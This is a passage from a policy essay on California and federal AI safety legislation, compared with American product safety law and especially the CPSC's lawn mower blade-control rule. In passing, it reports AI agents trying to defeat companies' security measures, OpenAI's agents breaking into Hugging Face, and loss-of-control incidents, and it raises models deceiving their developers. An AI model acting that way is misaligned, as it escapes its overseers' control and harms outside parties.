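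For a company with $20 billion in annual revenue, the largest European fine would be about $600 million, while the largest single Californian penalty would be $1 million, or 0.005% of revenue. Coglianese and Lazer stress that regulating plans works only if the expected penalty is large enough to change what firms do. One Californian fine is too small to deter a frontier developer by itself. But the attorney general might count many violations in one episode, since the statute doesn't specify how to count them, and a public finding that a company broke its own safety rules could hurt it more than the fine.

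New York's law may also help other states. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes sharing confidential safety reports between states through an existing platform for financial regulators.

### Where federal preemption stands

Congress can override, or preempt, state laws, and California's SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it. The state's Office of Emergency Services can also let developers report incidents under a federal standard that is equivalent or stricter. Developers that do so violate SB 53 if they break the federal standard. Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026) finds similar provisions in New York and Illinois.

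So far Congress hasn't used this power. The Senate removed a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill in July 2025. That December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court, but an executive order cannot repeal a state statute. Six months later, the Associated Press' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations. Some are forging ahead* (2026) reported that states were "increasingly" regulating AI. Congress had not passed a comprehensive AI law by 1 September 2026, when Morrison Foerster published its review. On 18 November, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, was proposing to strengthen the state's rules, according to Rubio-Licht's *Newsom pitches California AI rules as US template* (2026). As of December 2026, the state laws therefore stand, though a federal statute could still displace them.

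The dispute is now partly about what would replace the state laws. In June 2026 OpenAI proposed "reverse federalism", in which Congress would write the main provisions of the California, New York and Illinois laws into federal law and then preempt the states. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) notes that the plan came out in the same week as the Great American AI Act, a bipartisan draft from Representatives Obernolte and Trahan. A single federal law would cover the whole country and spare developers from following several similar ones. But it could also stop California from adding stronger requirements if the first ones proved too weak, which is a considerable drawback for supporters who present these requirements as a first step.

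### Trust but verify

Supporters of these laws often describe them as "trust but verify", a phrase from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), a study prepared for Newsom. The fullest recent defence is *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, Singer and colleagues, 2026), written for the Carnegie Endowment. It argues that lawmakers face an "evidence dilemma" because acting too early may lock in rules that don't work, while waiting may leave people exposed to serious harm. SB 53 lets companies design their own precautions but makes them disclose evidence that officials can check and later lawmakers can use.

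Readers should know that some of the people involved have since joined organizations with a stake in the subject, though this doesn't make the argument wrong. One of the writers now works at Anthropic, another works at California's Office of Emergency Services, and Dean Ball, who advised the project, is at OpenAI.

Bailey calls mandated transparency "the right starting point" for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can follow, and values it for holding developers to their safety commitments. Support extends to people who are usually wary of regulation. The libertarian Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* prefers SB 53 to SB 1047, an earlier and stricter California bill that Newsom vetoed, though it adds that the law's value depends on how well the state carries it out. The requirements also add fairly little burden for careful companies. Brookings'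 *What is California's AI safety law* points out that much of SB 53 codifies what the major developers already claim to do. Making these practices mandatory makes it harder for a competitor to gain by doing less.

Critics object that a company's stated intentions are not evidence that its models are safe. A developer could publish a clear framework, follow it fully, and still release a dangerous model because it had set its thresholds too high or its tests had missed something. The record of the meat plants shows that this worry is realistic.

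Defenders can reply that SB 53 requires developers to do more than state their intentions. Developers must also publish summaries of their test results and report serious incidents, and employees can expose a developer's false account. If nobody yet knows how to specify a safe model, a detailed government rule might be no better than the companies' own plans, and officials would learn less from it. Ziosi and colleagues agree that SB 53 "will not, and should not, be the final chapter". They want California to build up independent evaluation and make sure the state receives enough information about serious incidents.

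This reply is a convincing argument about learning but a much weaker one about present safety. The developer writes the summaries, chooses most of the tests and may redact what it publishes to protect trade secrets or security. SB 53 itself gives officials no power to inspect a developer's premises, test its models or order an audit, so the law relies more on trusting developers than on checking their claims. Officials can still learn a great deal from the reports, provided someone has the authority to act on what they learn. The plan Newsom announced in November would supply some of that authority. According to Rubio-Licht, it includes baseline safety standards, mandatory third-party oversight and an emergency power to shut AI systems down. Rules like these would stop each company from deciding for itself how much safety to promise.

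## The case for binding requirements set from outside the companies

Some people think developers should not decide for themselves how much safety is enough. They want a government or an independent body to set minimum requirements for every frontier developer and check that each one meets them. Companies could still write their own frameworks, but the law would limit how lenient those could be.

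### Why a company's own rules may fall short

Competition gives a developer a reason to promise only safety measures that won't put it behind its rivals. Suppose two developers could each make a model safer by testing it for two more months. If both do so, neither loses customers to the other, but if only one does, its rival gains a two-month lead. Both may then skip the tests, even if each would have waited if the other did. A developer that foresees this will probably leave the tests out of its framework or word the promise loosely. A legal requirement removes the disadvantage of testing longer, but only if it covers all the serious competitors.

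Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, said in support of a bill that developers neglect basic safety practices because "nobody has the time, and companies are not willing to risk falling behind" (White, *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills*). Some people who still work in the industry also want binding rules. Mowshowitz (2026), in *RTFB*, reports that Jason Wolfe of OpenAI supports both of the main bills now before California's legislature, and that Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind hopes Google will support them.

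The threat of lawsuits only partly solves this problem, because a company can lose no more than it owns. If a catastrophe did ten times as much damage as the developer was worth, the victims would bear at least nine-tenths of the cost. The developer therefore has too little reason to prevent it, even if courts work perfectly.

Supporters also argue that catastrophic risks are too dangerous to learn about from accidents. When a crib is badly designed, the Consumer Product Safety Commission can see the injuries in hospital records and push for a better standard. Some AI harms might leave no such opportunity. *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), an analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection for California's legislators, quotes current and former employees of AI companies who warn that losing control of AI could end in human extinction. This is a good reason to act before anyone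 is hurt, but officials would have to choose precautions with little experience of failure to show them which ones work.

Finally, a safety framework hardly binds a developer that can rewrite it. SB 53 lets a developer drop a commitment and explain the change afterwards. The public most needs a requirement when the developer finds it inconvenient, and a requirement set from outside the company would still apply then.

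### What supporters want

Supporters' proposals differ, but most draw on four ideas. One is a common risk threshold, which, unlike a capability threshold, directly limits how much danger a developer may impose on the public. For example, a regulator might allow no more than a one-in-a-million chance per year of an accident that kills a thousand people. Nobody can yet estimate such probabilities reliably for AI, so bills tend to use looser legal standards or name particular dangers.

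Supporters of binding rules want third-party audits, in which an outside body checks whether a company did what its framework or the law requires. They also want the government to be able to halt training or deployment in an emergency. OpenAI stopped some of its own training for two weeks in 2026, which shows that halts are feasible.

The strictest option is to require approval before release. A drug company has to convince the regulator that a new medicine is safe before selling it. Under SB 53, a developer can release a model without convincing anyone that it is safe, and the state has to prove a violation afterwards. If approval were required, doubts about a model's safety would delay the developer's release rather than leave the public exposed to the risk.

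### SB 1047

California came close to adopting some of these ideas in 2024. Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047 covered models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations at a cost above $100 million. Under the final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), a developer would have had to do the following:

1. Before training, protect the model against theft, write a safety protocol, and make sure it could shut the model down completely.
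2. Before release, assess whether the model could cause "critical harm", such as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure.
3. Take reasonable care to prevent such harm, and not release the model if an unreasonable risk remained.
4. Hire an outside auditor every year, and report safety incidents to the attorney general within 72 hours.

The developer would still have written its own protocol, but a court could have found that following a weak one fell short of reasonable care. SB 53 has no equivalent test. SB 1047's penalties were also larger. For a first violation that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the maximum would have been 10% of the computing cost of training the model, which is at least $10 million for any model the bill covered.

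The legislature amended SB 1047 ten times before passing it in August 2024. In *Guide to SB 1047*, Mowshowitz traces many of the last amendments to Anthropic and considers some clear improvements, although a few compromises weakened the bill's protections.

Governor Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047 in September 2024. He objected that it singled out models by size and cost, when smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. But he agreed in his veto message that California should not wait for a catastrophe before acting, according to the committee analysis *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025).

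Newsom was right about the threshold. Anthropic trained Claude 3.7, one of the leading models of early 2025, with just under 10^26 operations for a few tens of millions of dollars, so SB 1047 would not have covered it. An earlier draft of the bill also covered any model likely to perform as well as the largest ones, but legislators removed that clause under political pressure.

Wiener returned with SB 53, which lawmakers weakened after the technology industry lobbied them, according to *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025). Companies can thus influence outside requirements too, but only through a legislature.

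### AB 1 and SB 27

Newsom has since moved closer to Wiener's position. In September 2026 he ordered state agencies to draft new safety rules, including the "kill switch" he had vetoed two years earlier, as Kuang (2026) reports in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*. The Governor of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) cites apparent attempts to make biological weapons with AI, and AI agents that tried to defeat companies' security measures.

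On 7 December legislators introduced more than a dozen AI bills. AB 1, the ASSURE Act, would build on SB 53. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026), a summary by the bill's author, describes these main changes:

- The state would assign evaluators to work inside large frontier developers.
- Developers would have to assess a model for catastrophic risk before using it internally, as well as before releasing it.
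- They would report critical safety incidents within 24 hours, or within one hour if lives were at imminent risk. The definition would expand to cover the loss-of-control incidents of summer 2026.
- California's Office of Emergency Services could issue emergency orders to contain an incident or make a company disclose information about it. These powers would extend to stopping the training of a model, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *California lawmakers introduce Assure Act to place auditors inside AI firms* (2026).

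AB 1 would also change which developers are covered. Mowshowitz puts its computing threshold at 10^25 operations, a tenth of SB 53's. The bill would define a large developer as one that spends more than $100 million a year on frontier research and development, whereas SB 53's definition is based on revenue. AB 1 would therefore cover a well-funded laboratory that had nothing to sell yet. It also treats recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build more capable AI models, as a catastrophic risk, so developers would have to address it in their frameworks.

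When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, SB 53 did not clearly require a report, and the public relied on the companies to describe what had happened. Under AB 1, OpenAI would have had a day to report the incident, the state could have ordered the company to contain the agents, and an evaluator might already have been on site.

SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, goes further and would let the state slow AI development down. Senator Josh Becker, who introduced it, told Focal News, in *California Lawmakers Open Session with Sweeping AI Safety Bills* (2026), that self-improving AI could bring an "explosive growth in capabilities" beyond human control. Large developers would report every month how they divide their computing power between reducing risk, research and development, and serving customers, and independent evaluators would verify the figures. Data Governance Signal's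 *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act* explains that the Office of Emergency Services could then:

- limit the computing power used to build more capable models;
- require a minimum share for reducing risk; and
- delay or restrict a company's internal use of models that automate AI research.

A California bill to cap computing power for self-improving AI targets the five fastest-moving laboratories, and the state would adjust the caps every quarter, according to Focal News (*California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI*, 2026).

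A limit expressed as a share of computing power lets a company do more research as its total computing power grows. If a company uses 60% of its computers for research, a 40% cap would make it move a third of that work elsewhere. But if the company then doubled its total computing power, it could do more research than before and still obey the cap. Mowshowitz, who endorses both bills, expects "very good objections" to SB 27's main provisions. He would not have endorsed such a bill a year earlier, but supports it now because he thinks recursive self-improvement could be less than a year away. The case for SB 27 depends much more on that forecast than the case for AB 1, which makes sense even if the forecast is wrong.

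| Idea | SB 1047 | AB 1 | SB 27 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common limit on risk | No release with an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm | Names self-improvement as a catastrophic risk | Limits on computing power for building more capable models |
| Outside checks | Yearly audit by a firm the developer hires | Evaluators the state assigns | Independent checks of monthly reports |
| Approval before release | No | No, but a risk assessment first | No, but the state can delay some internal use |
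| Power to halt | The developer must be able to shut a model down | The state can issue emergency orders | The state can limit research and internal use |

The legislature has yet to consider AB 1 or SB 27, and its session begins in earnest on 4 January 2027. Attorney General Rob Bonta backs both bills. Newsom and the governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, have each expressed support for new AI safety measures, though this doesn't commit Becerra to signing either bill. Other lawmakers want to go further, and KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026) describes a package that includes a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI.

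### Steamboats, medicines and meat

The history of American safety law offers some support for outside requirements. In April 1838 all four boilers of the steamboat *Moselle* exploded near Cincinnati, leaving about 150 people dead or missing. Congress passed a law that year requiring inspections and "suitable" lifeboats, but did not define "suitable" or specify how safe a boiler had to be. Local judges, who knew little about steamboats, chose the inspectors, and most people who did know about steamboats had money in the business.

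After the *Henry Clay* burned in 1852 with about 500 passengers and two lifeboats, Congress wrote much more detailed rules. They specified boiler materials and required pressure tests and licences for pilots and engineers, but enforcement remained local. In 1865 the *Sultana* sailed with a badly repaired boiler, badly overloaded with more than 2,400 people. The boiler exploded and an estimated 1,700 people died. In 1871 Congress created a national inspection service whose inspectors had to meet uniform qualifications.

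This history suggests that vague duties do little and that detailed ones also fail without competent enforcement. The lesson applies to SB 1047's "reasonable care" as well as to SB 53. But a steamboat inspector could fill a boiler with water under pressure and see whether it held, while AI evaluators have no comparable test for whether a model will deceive its developer. Congress also took 33 years and several disasters to get the steamboat law right, which is a troubling precedent if, as some people argue, even one AI disaster may be too many.

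Drug regulation is a closer match. The Pure Food and Drug Act of 1906 required honest labels but did not require companies to prove that a drug was safe or effective. The Supreme Court then held that the act did not cover false claims about a drug's effects, so a seller could promise to cure cancer as long as the listed ingredients were correct. Congress did not require evidence of safety for new drugs until 1938, after a poisonous medicine had killed more than 100 people. Disclosure under SB 53 has a similar limit, though the comparison is a little unfair because developers must also follow their plans.

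Congress put federal inspectors in slaughterhouses in 1906, after Upton Sinclair's novel *The Jungle* had disgusted the public. The large meatpackers first resisted the law and then supported it, partly because taxpayers would pay for the inspections. The law also helped them regain customers and burdened their smaller competitors more. The inspectors could see diseased animals and filthy floors but not bacteria. Ninety years later, the government added a requirement that meat plants write their own hazard plans. The history of meat inspection is therefore better evidence for combining outside inspection with company plans than for using either one alone.

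### Objections and replies

Many critics doubt that officials know enough to regulate AI. The steamboat judges had the same problem, and the people who understand frontier models best tend to work for the companies that make them. Supporters reply that the state can borrow or train experts. In September 2026 Newsom signed legislation to certify independent organisations that review AI models, and to set standards of independence for AI auditors. Because there are few frontier developers, California needs only a small number of very good evaluators, though it may still struggle to recruit them. In October, lawmakers were still learning what evaluators do, according to News From The States' *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026).

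Fixed requirements can also stay in force after the technology they were written for has changed. Britain's Locomotive Act of 1865 limited road vehicles to four miles per hour, or two in towns, and required someone to walk ahead with a red flag. Parliament wrote the act for heavy steam engines, but it also applied to the much lighter cars that came later. Both rules lasted until 1896, and some commentators blame the act for Britain's loss of its early lead in cars.

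The usual answer is to put the goal in the statute and let an agency update the details, as SB 27's quarterly adjustments would. The state would first have to make formal findings and consider less burdensome options. Having to make similar findings slowed the CPSC, so adjusting the limits four times a year may be difficult. Without the findings, however, officials could restrict a company's research with little justification.

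Audits might become a formality in which a friendly firm checks the paperwork and approves it. AB 1 addresses this by having the state choose the evaluators and place them inside the company all year. Nuclear regulation already works like this, with resident inspectors who keep offices at power plants but report to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. State selection should prevent a developer from shopping for a lenient auditor. But evaluators could still grow sympathetic to the people they work beside every day, which was also a worry with meat inspectors, and the arrangement doesn't help if they lack good tests.

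Companies might also leave California, where 32 of the world's top 50 private AI companies are based, according to Newsom's order. Supporters can answer that the state could regulate anyone who offers a model to Californians, so moving would achieve little unless the company also gave up its customers there. This argument works well for rules about releasing models but less well for SB 27's limits on research, because a company could do that research in another state without any of it reaching a Californian customer. A federal law would close this gap. Focal News quotes Irene Liu of Stanford Law School, who thinks California feels the need to act partly because "the federal government is not taking any steps."

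### What would support or weaken this case

If supporters of binding rules are right about competition, developers would probably weaken or delay their safety promises when rivals catch up, especially promises that would postpone a valuable release, and keep them more reliably once the same duty binds everyone. Supporters would also expect evaluators with access to a company's systems to find serious problems that its own reports left out. In other industries, they would expect binding requirements to reduce injuries that voluntary standards had failed to prevent, at a cost that seems reasonable for the harm avoided.

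The case would be weaker if developers regularly gave up profitable releases to follow their own frameworks, or if government evaluators found little that the companies had not already disclosed. It would also be weaker if mandatory standards in other industries mostly copied what manufacturers were already doing, or cost far more than the injuries they prevented.

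## What the lawn mower rule achieved and what it cost

The CPSC's rule for walk-behind power lawn mowers, in force since 1982, is a good test of whether mandatory standards come too late, cost too much or merely copy industry practice. The agency set precise requirements and published estimates of their cost and the injuries they would prevent. Manufacturers then challenged the rule in court, and economists later studied whether injuries fell.

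### From petition to rule

The blade of a rotary mower spins under the housing at up to about 200 miles per hour. In the late 1970s the CPSC estimated that these blades injured about 77,000 Americans a year, about 9,900 of whom lost at least one finger or toe.

The process began in August 1973, when the manufacturers' trade association, the Outdoor Power Equipment Institute (OPEI), asked the CPSC to develop a mandatory standard and to use the industry's voluntary standard as the text. The CPSC agreed to develop a standard but refused to use the industry's text. It then invited outsiders to write a draft, and in October 1974 it chose Consumers Union, the non-profit publisher of *Consumer Reports*, from four groups that had offered. The CPSC (1974) contributed $66,745 and set a deadline of 19 December, about two months away. Consumers Union worked through committees that included consumers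 and manufacturers, and delivered its draft in July 1975.

The draft covered almost every way a mower can hurt someone, including thrown stones, burns, electric shocks and overturning. The CPSC spent 22 months turning it into a formal proposal, which drew more than 100 comments. In June 1978 the agency decided to deal first with blade injuries from walk-behind mowers. It issued the rule in February 1979 and gave manufacturers until the end of 1981 to comply, then later extended the deadline to 30 June 1982.

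Almost nine years passed from the petition until the main requirements took effect. Choosing a drafter took 14 months and drafting took nine. The CPSC's own revisions took more than three and a half years, and manufacturers then had 40 months to prepare. The agency chose a long preparation period because it expected a shorter one to cause parts shortages, raise prices and hurt small firms that depended on their suppliers for engineering advice. The lawsuit added little or no delay, since the court ruled while manufacturers were still preparing.

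### The foot probe, the blade control and the label

The rule, in the CPSC's *Safety Standard for Walk-Behind Power Lawn Mowers* (2012), has three main parts. One is a foot probe test, which protects people while they are holding the handle. A tester pushes a model foot under the back of the mower, with the housing at its highest setting and the blade at its lowest, and the foot must not reach the blade's path. Manufacturers pass this test by fitting shields, so the rule also requires the shields to withstand a 50-pound pull for ten seconds and not to stop the mower when it rolls over a small obstacle.

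The blade control protects people who let go of the handle, for instance to clear wet grass from the discharge chute, where the clippings come out. The blade turns only while the operator holds a control on the handle, and it must stop completely within three seconds of release. Restarting it takes a second action, so that one accidental touch cannot start the blade.

The last part is a warning label. It reads "DANGER, KEEP HANDS and FEET AWAY" and shows a blade cutting into a finger.

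The CPSC expected some owners to disable the blade control. The simplest way to stop a blade is to stop the engine, but the owner of a mower with a pull cord would then have to pull the cord again after every pause. Someone who emptied the grass bag ten times in an afternoon might tie the control down instead. The 1979 rule therefore required mowers with only a manual starter to stop the blade while the engine kept running, which in practice meant fitting a clutch to disconnect the blade and a brake to stop it. The rule allowed a mower to stop the blade by stopping the engine only if it had a power starter. The precaution was reasonable because many drivers in the 1970s had bypassed a system that stopped a car from starting until they fastened their seat belts.

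### Why three seconds

The CPSC wanted the blade to stop before anyone could reach it, so it had to find out how long it takes a person to reach the blade. It relied mainly on four studies, which a federal appeals court, the Fifth Circuit, described in detail in its ruling on the rule, *Southland Mower Company v. Consumer Product Safety Commission* (1980).

In the CPSC's own study, five people let go of the control and went straight to the blade. They took 2.81 seconds on average at a casual pace and 1.79 seconds when they hurried. When they walked around the front of the mower, the casual average rose to 4.25 seconds. Recordings from the University of Iowa gave times between 2 and 3.5 seconds. The largest study, at Eckerd College in Florida, tested 100 people 25 times each on a mower simulator. An early summary gave a range of 1.66 to 4.90 seconds, but the final report gave 0.6 to 3.3 seconds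 without explaining the difference. The fourth study had only preliminary results, with an average below three seconds.

Safety alone would have justified a limit shorter than three seconds. In seven of the nine casual, direct approaches that the CPSC timed, the person reached the blade in less than three seconds. The blade would have been slowing by then but could still have been moving.

Cost explains much of the choice of stopping time. OPEI estimated that a seven-second blade stop would add $10 to the price of a mower with a pull cord, a five-second stop $15, and a three-second stop with a brake and clutch $34.50. A consumer advocate, John Hayward, argued for two seconds or less. OPEI argued that three seconds was too strict, because people are wary of a noisy machine and a coasting blade does less damage. The court rejected OPEI's argument because it found no evidence that people would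 approach a real mower more slowly, and it rejected Hayward's because a standard need not protect everyone.

The CPSC also considered allowing blades that were harmless to touch, or mowers whose blades a hand could not reach, but it had no good test for either. People suggested testing blades on a vinyl-wrapped dowel, surgical tubing or chicken legs, but nobody could show that any of these reacted like a human hand. The agency estimated that developing proper tests would take five staff-years and $500,000, and decided not to wait. Instead it regulated how quickly the blade stopped, which anyone with a suitable timer could measure. As a result, some promising designs did not satisfy the rule, although the CPSC did exempt mowers that cut with flexible line.

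### Whether the rule was worth its price

The CPSC compared costs and benefits for a single mower:

1. The 77,000 yearly injuries cost about $253 million, or $3,300 each, without counting pain and suffering.
2. Americans used about 40 million mowers, so each one had roughly a 1 in 520 chance of injuring someone in a given year. The expected cost was $3,300 divided by 520, or about $6.35 per mower per year.
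3. The rule would reduce this cost by 83%, which would save about $5.30 a year.
4. It would add about $35 to the price of a mower that lasted eight years, or about $4.40 a year.
5. The owner would therefore come out about $0.90 a year ahead.

OPEI objected that only an eighth of all mowers would be new after the first year, so injury costs would fall by just $0.70 per mower while buyers paid $4.40. The court recognized that OPEI had mistakenly spread the benefit across every mower in the country but counted the cost only for people who bought a new one. Those buyers would get the full $5.30 benefit.

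The overall figures hide a large difference between the parts of the rule, as the CPSC's published findings show:

| Part of the rule | Injuries prevented per year | Added price per mower | Total cost per year | Injury costs saved per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foot probe and shields | 13,000 | $4 | $22 million | $46 million |
| Blade control | 46,500 | $31 | $167 million | $165 million |
| Whole rule | About 60,000 | $35 | $189 million | $211 million |

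The shields were expected to save twice what they cost, while the blade control would only about break even. These estimates don't count pain. If avoiding the pain of a blade injury is worth even $50, the blade control's benefits slightly exceed its cost on these figures, and most people would surely pay far more than that to avoid losing a finger. The CPSC expected the whole rule to prevent 6,800 of the 7,300 finger amputations each year. However, buyers would pay at the start and benefit over eight years, and the figures in the table don't discount the later benefits.

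The CPSC expected the rule to raise prices by about 7% for self-propelled mowers with power restart, but by about 30% for petrol push mowers with a pull cord.

### What the court upheld and struck down

OPEI and several manufacturers challenged almost every part of the rule, and the Fifth Circuit upheld nearly all of it in June 1980. They argued that the three-second limit dictated a design, since only two known mechanisms could meet it. The court disagreed because manufacturers could choose between those mechanisms or invent another. The challengers also argued that brake-clutches were unreliable. One manufacturer had tested 19 mowers with them, and none had worked properly for 250 hours. But a federal agency had used 50 such mowers in ten locations for four months without a brake-clutch failure, and at least two manufacturers were already selling mowers that complied.

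The court struck down only the requirement to test the discharge chute with the foot probe. The CPSC had studied 36 foot injuries and found one in which an operator had put a foot into the chute while holding the handle. The sample wasn't random, and the judges would not draw conclusions from a single accident.

The industry's own voluntary standard already required a probe test of the chute, so OPEI was asking the court to remove a federal test that its members' engineers had themselves considered sensible. The court replied that a private standard can help show that a federal requirement is reasonable but cannot prove that the requirement is needed. This supports Cheit's point that a private committee can rely on engineering judgement where an agency needs evidence that will satisfy a judge.

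However, the court upheld the strength test for shields even though the CPSC had found few injuries from broken ones. Everyone accepted that mowers needed rear shields, and a shield that breaks is obviously useless. The judges quoted a Senate report that called it "primitive to wait until a number of people have lost their lives" when an injury is clearly coming.

The court also confirmed that the more severe an injury is, the less likely it has to be before an agency can act. In an earlier case about swimming pool slides, the same court had accepted that even a one-in-ten-million risk of paralysis could justify a rule, as long as the rule would reduce the risk at an acceptable cost. That reasoning would help a regulator concerned with catastrophic risks from AI, because there are few past disasters to count. But the regulator would still have to show that its remedy was likely to work, which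 the CPSC had failed to do for the slides.

### What Congress changed in 1981

Congress loosened the rule before the blade control took effect. Section 1212 of the 1981 budget act, the same law that made the CPSC prefer voluntary standards, created two exceptions to the requirement that mowers with only a manual starter keep their engines running. Such a mower could now stop its blade by stopping the engine if:

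- its starter was within 24 inches of the top of the handle; or
- it had a foot shield around the whole housing.

In 1979 the CPSC considered a design that stopped the engine and required a manual restart, but rejected it and other alternatives as unfeasible or less effective. Congress later overruled that judgement but kept the three-second limit. The operator still had to hold the control continuously, and restarting the blade still took a second action.

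The change probably saved buyers a good deal of money. The CPSC had expected the blade control to add $32.50 to the price of a pull-cord mower with a brake-clutch. It estimated that the handle controls and the brake accounted for at most $12.50 of that, so most of the rest was presumably for the clutch.

In exchange, owners of the simpler mowers had to restart the engine after every pause, the inconvenience that had worried the CPSC. The CPSC's *Power Lawn Mowers* later recommended an "engine kill" mower to shoppers who leave the clippings on the lawn, and suggested that those who collect them consider a brake-clutch, so that they can empty the bag without turning off the engine.

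The amendment came before manufacturers had to comply with the blade-control requirement, so none ever had to meet the version that the CPSC had defended in court. Any injuries that the blade control has prevented are evidence for the looser, amended version. The $35 estimate is for the stricter version, which never fully took effect.

### Whether injuries fell

The most direct evidence is *Labeling and performance standards for product safety* (Moore and Magat, 1996), which found that the three-second blade control reduced injuries but the warning label had no measurable effect. The label became mandatory two and a half years before the blade control, which should make their effects easier to separate.

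The result for the label is weaker evidence against warnings than it seems, because practically all mowers already had some kind of warning label and the rule mostly replaced one with another. The rule made a difference where it required a blade control, which few mowers already had.

A fall in injuries doesn't prove that the rule's benefits exceeded its costs. If the rule had saved only about 11% less than the CPSC predicted, the measurable savings would have been smaller than the predicted cost. The actual cost was probably lower than predicted, though, because Congress added exceptions. The evidence that the blade control made mowers safer is therefore much stronger than the evidence that its benefits exceeded its costs by any particular amount.

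Another economist, Viscusi (1985), found no clear evidence in *Consumer Behavior and the Safety Effects of Product Safety Regulation* that the CPSC's work in general had made products safer, and concluded that any benefit was too small to estimate reliably. But this was only three years after the mower rule took effect, and mowers last about eight years, so more than half of those in use would still have been old ones. Looking at many products together can also hide the effect of one good rule. Magat and Moore's study of bicycle standards, in *Consumer Product Safety Regulation in the United States and the United Kingdom*, found small reductions in accidents that similar studies had missed, apparently because it looked at a specific standard.

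The CPSC's injury figures from before and after the rule don't show that injuries fell by half, because they measure different things. Its estimate of 77,000 injuries a year before the rule covers only contact with the blade. Its figure of 37,000 for 1986 covers all hospital-treated injuries from walk-behind mowers, including those from thrown objects. The 77,000 probably includes many injuries that never reached a hospital, since in 1974 the CPSC put emergency-room injuries from all power mowers at just 60,500. When it announced the rule, the CPSC also said that blade contact caused 64% of injuries from walk-behind mowers, which implies a total of about 120,000 a year before the rule.

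A fairer comparison is between the 37,000 hospital-treated injuries in 1986 and the average of 35,000 a year from 2013 to 2015. The decline is small, even though about half the mowers in use in 1986 would have been older than the rule. Injuries per person fell by more, because the American population grew by about a third in the meantime, but neither count separates blade injuries from the rest. The counts give no reason to reject Moore and Magat's finding, but they cast doubt on whether national totals can confirm the CPSC's forecast of 46,500 fewer injuries.

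Injuries to children fell more clearly, but the mower rule is unlikely to be the main reason. *Children treated for lawn mower-related injuries in US emergency departments, 1990-2014* (Ren, Smith and colleagues, 2017) found that the yearly injury rate for all types of mower dropped by 59.9% over that period. Most walk-behind mowers would already have complied with the federal rule by 1990. The researchers do not know what caused the decline, though they think design improvements under the industry's voluntary standard probably contributed.

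### Riding mowers under a voluntary standard

The federal rule never covered riding mowers, so the industry's voluntary standard for them is a useful comparison. Riding mowers were causing about 75 deaths and 18,000 hospital-treated injuries a year when the standard was revised in 1986. The revision introduced a control that stops the blades when the operator leaves the normal position. According to the CPSC, most manufacturers had added the new safety features before the revision took effect in 1987. A voluntary committee could evidently adopt a device much like the one in the federal rule without a government order.

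The committee was less strict about mowing in reverse. When an adult backs up a riding mower, a small child behind it can end up under the blades. In 2003 the industry adopted a standard that requires the blades of most riding mowers to stop when the mower goes into reverse, but it lets manufacturers add an override switch. Ren and colleagues found that the switch was in front of the operator on almost all models that had one, so people could turn the blades back on without looking behind them. They recommended putting it behind the seat, so that the operator would have to turn around to use it.

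FairWarning's *Spinning blades, broken bodies and danger by design* (2019), an investigation by a non-profit news organisation, identified 133 cases since 2004 in which a riding mower had backed over a young child. Eight of the children died. One manufacturer, MTD, introduced mowers in 1982 that did not cut in reverse and had no override, and later boasted of two decades without such an accident. In 2005, when the voluntary standard was in effect and competitors were fitting overrides, MTD began fitting them too. It told FairWarning that it had seen "no discernible increase" in accidents since the change, but also that it didn't know how many had happened.

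This case suggests that competition can lead a manufacturer to drop a safety feature that customers find annoying. MTD had a stricter design and apparently a good record, but gave the design up when a weaker one met the industry standard. Elliot Kaye, a CPSC commissioner, told FairWarning that letting the industry regulate itself seemed to be failing consumers. But the CPSC had no immediate plans to act, and its acting chairman advised parents to keep children out of the mowing area.

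MTD defends the override as "a conscious choice" by the operator. OPEI made a similar argument in 1980, saying that owners who removed their shields had chosen the risk. The court rejected it because Congress wanted the CPSC to consider foreseeable misuse and there was no evidence that owners understood the danger. The argument is weaker still when a riding mower backs over a child, because the child didn't choose the risk.

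However, the comparison does not prove that a mandatory rule would have done better. FairWarning collected its cases from court records, news reports and interviews, so they cannot show whether accidents became more or less common after 2003. Ren and colleagues estimated 1,641 such injuries over 25 years, but they had too few actual cases for a detailed analysis. A Deere engineer testified in court that the company, which introduced the override design in the late 1990s, never checked whether its system reduced accidents. Congress had also compromised on the federal rule for the sake of cost and convenience, though it kept the requirement that the blade stop whenever the operator lets go.

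### A mixed record

The mower rule shows that an agency can make a product safer by requiring a feature that most of the industry has not adopted. The rule has also lasted well, because its blade-control requirement specifies a result and mowers have changed slowly. It was still in the Code of Federal Regulations (2026) in April 2026. The objection that mandatory standards merely copy industry practice holds for the label and parts of the shield requirements, but not for the blade control.

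The objection about delay is much stronger. Each year of delay pushed back full compliance by a year, which eventually meant about 60,000 more injuries if the CPSC's forecast was right. The agency could perhaps have adopted the industry's standard in 1973 and added the blade control later. But the ruling on the discharge chute suggests that the agency would still have had to prove the need for the tests it borrowed.

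The CPSC expected the rule to bring a small net benefit before counting pain, although manufacturers described it as a waste. Congress then kept the three-second stop but dropped what was probably its most expensive component. This is a reason to fix the result in law and let manufacturers contest how to achieve it. The nine-year process still produced a useful rule for lawn mowers, but it would be far too slow for AI models that developers replace within months.

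## When relying on voluntary product standards worked and when it failed

The CPSC overrode the industry's voluntary standard for walk-behind mowers, but it leaves voluntary standards in place for most products. A voluntary standard fails the law's two-part test if it is too weak or if too few firms comply. Both kinds of failure have happened, although some voluntary standards appear to have worked well without a federal rule.

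### Chain saws

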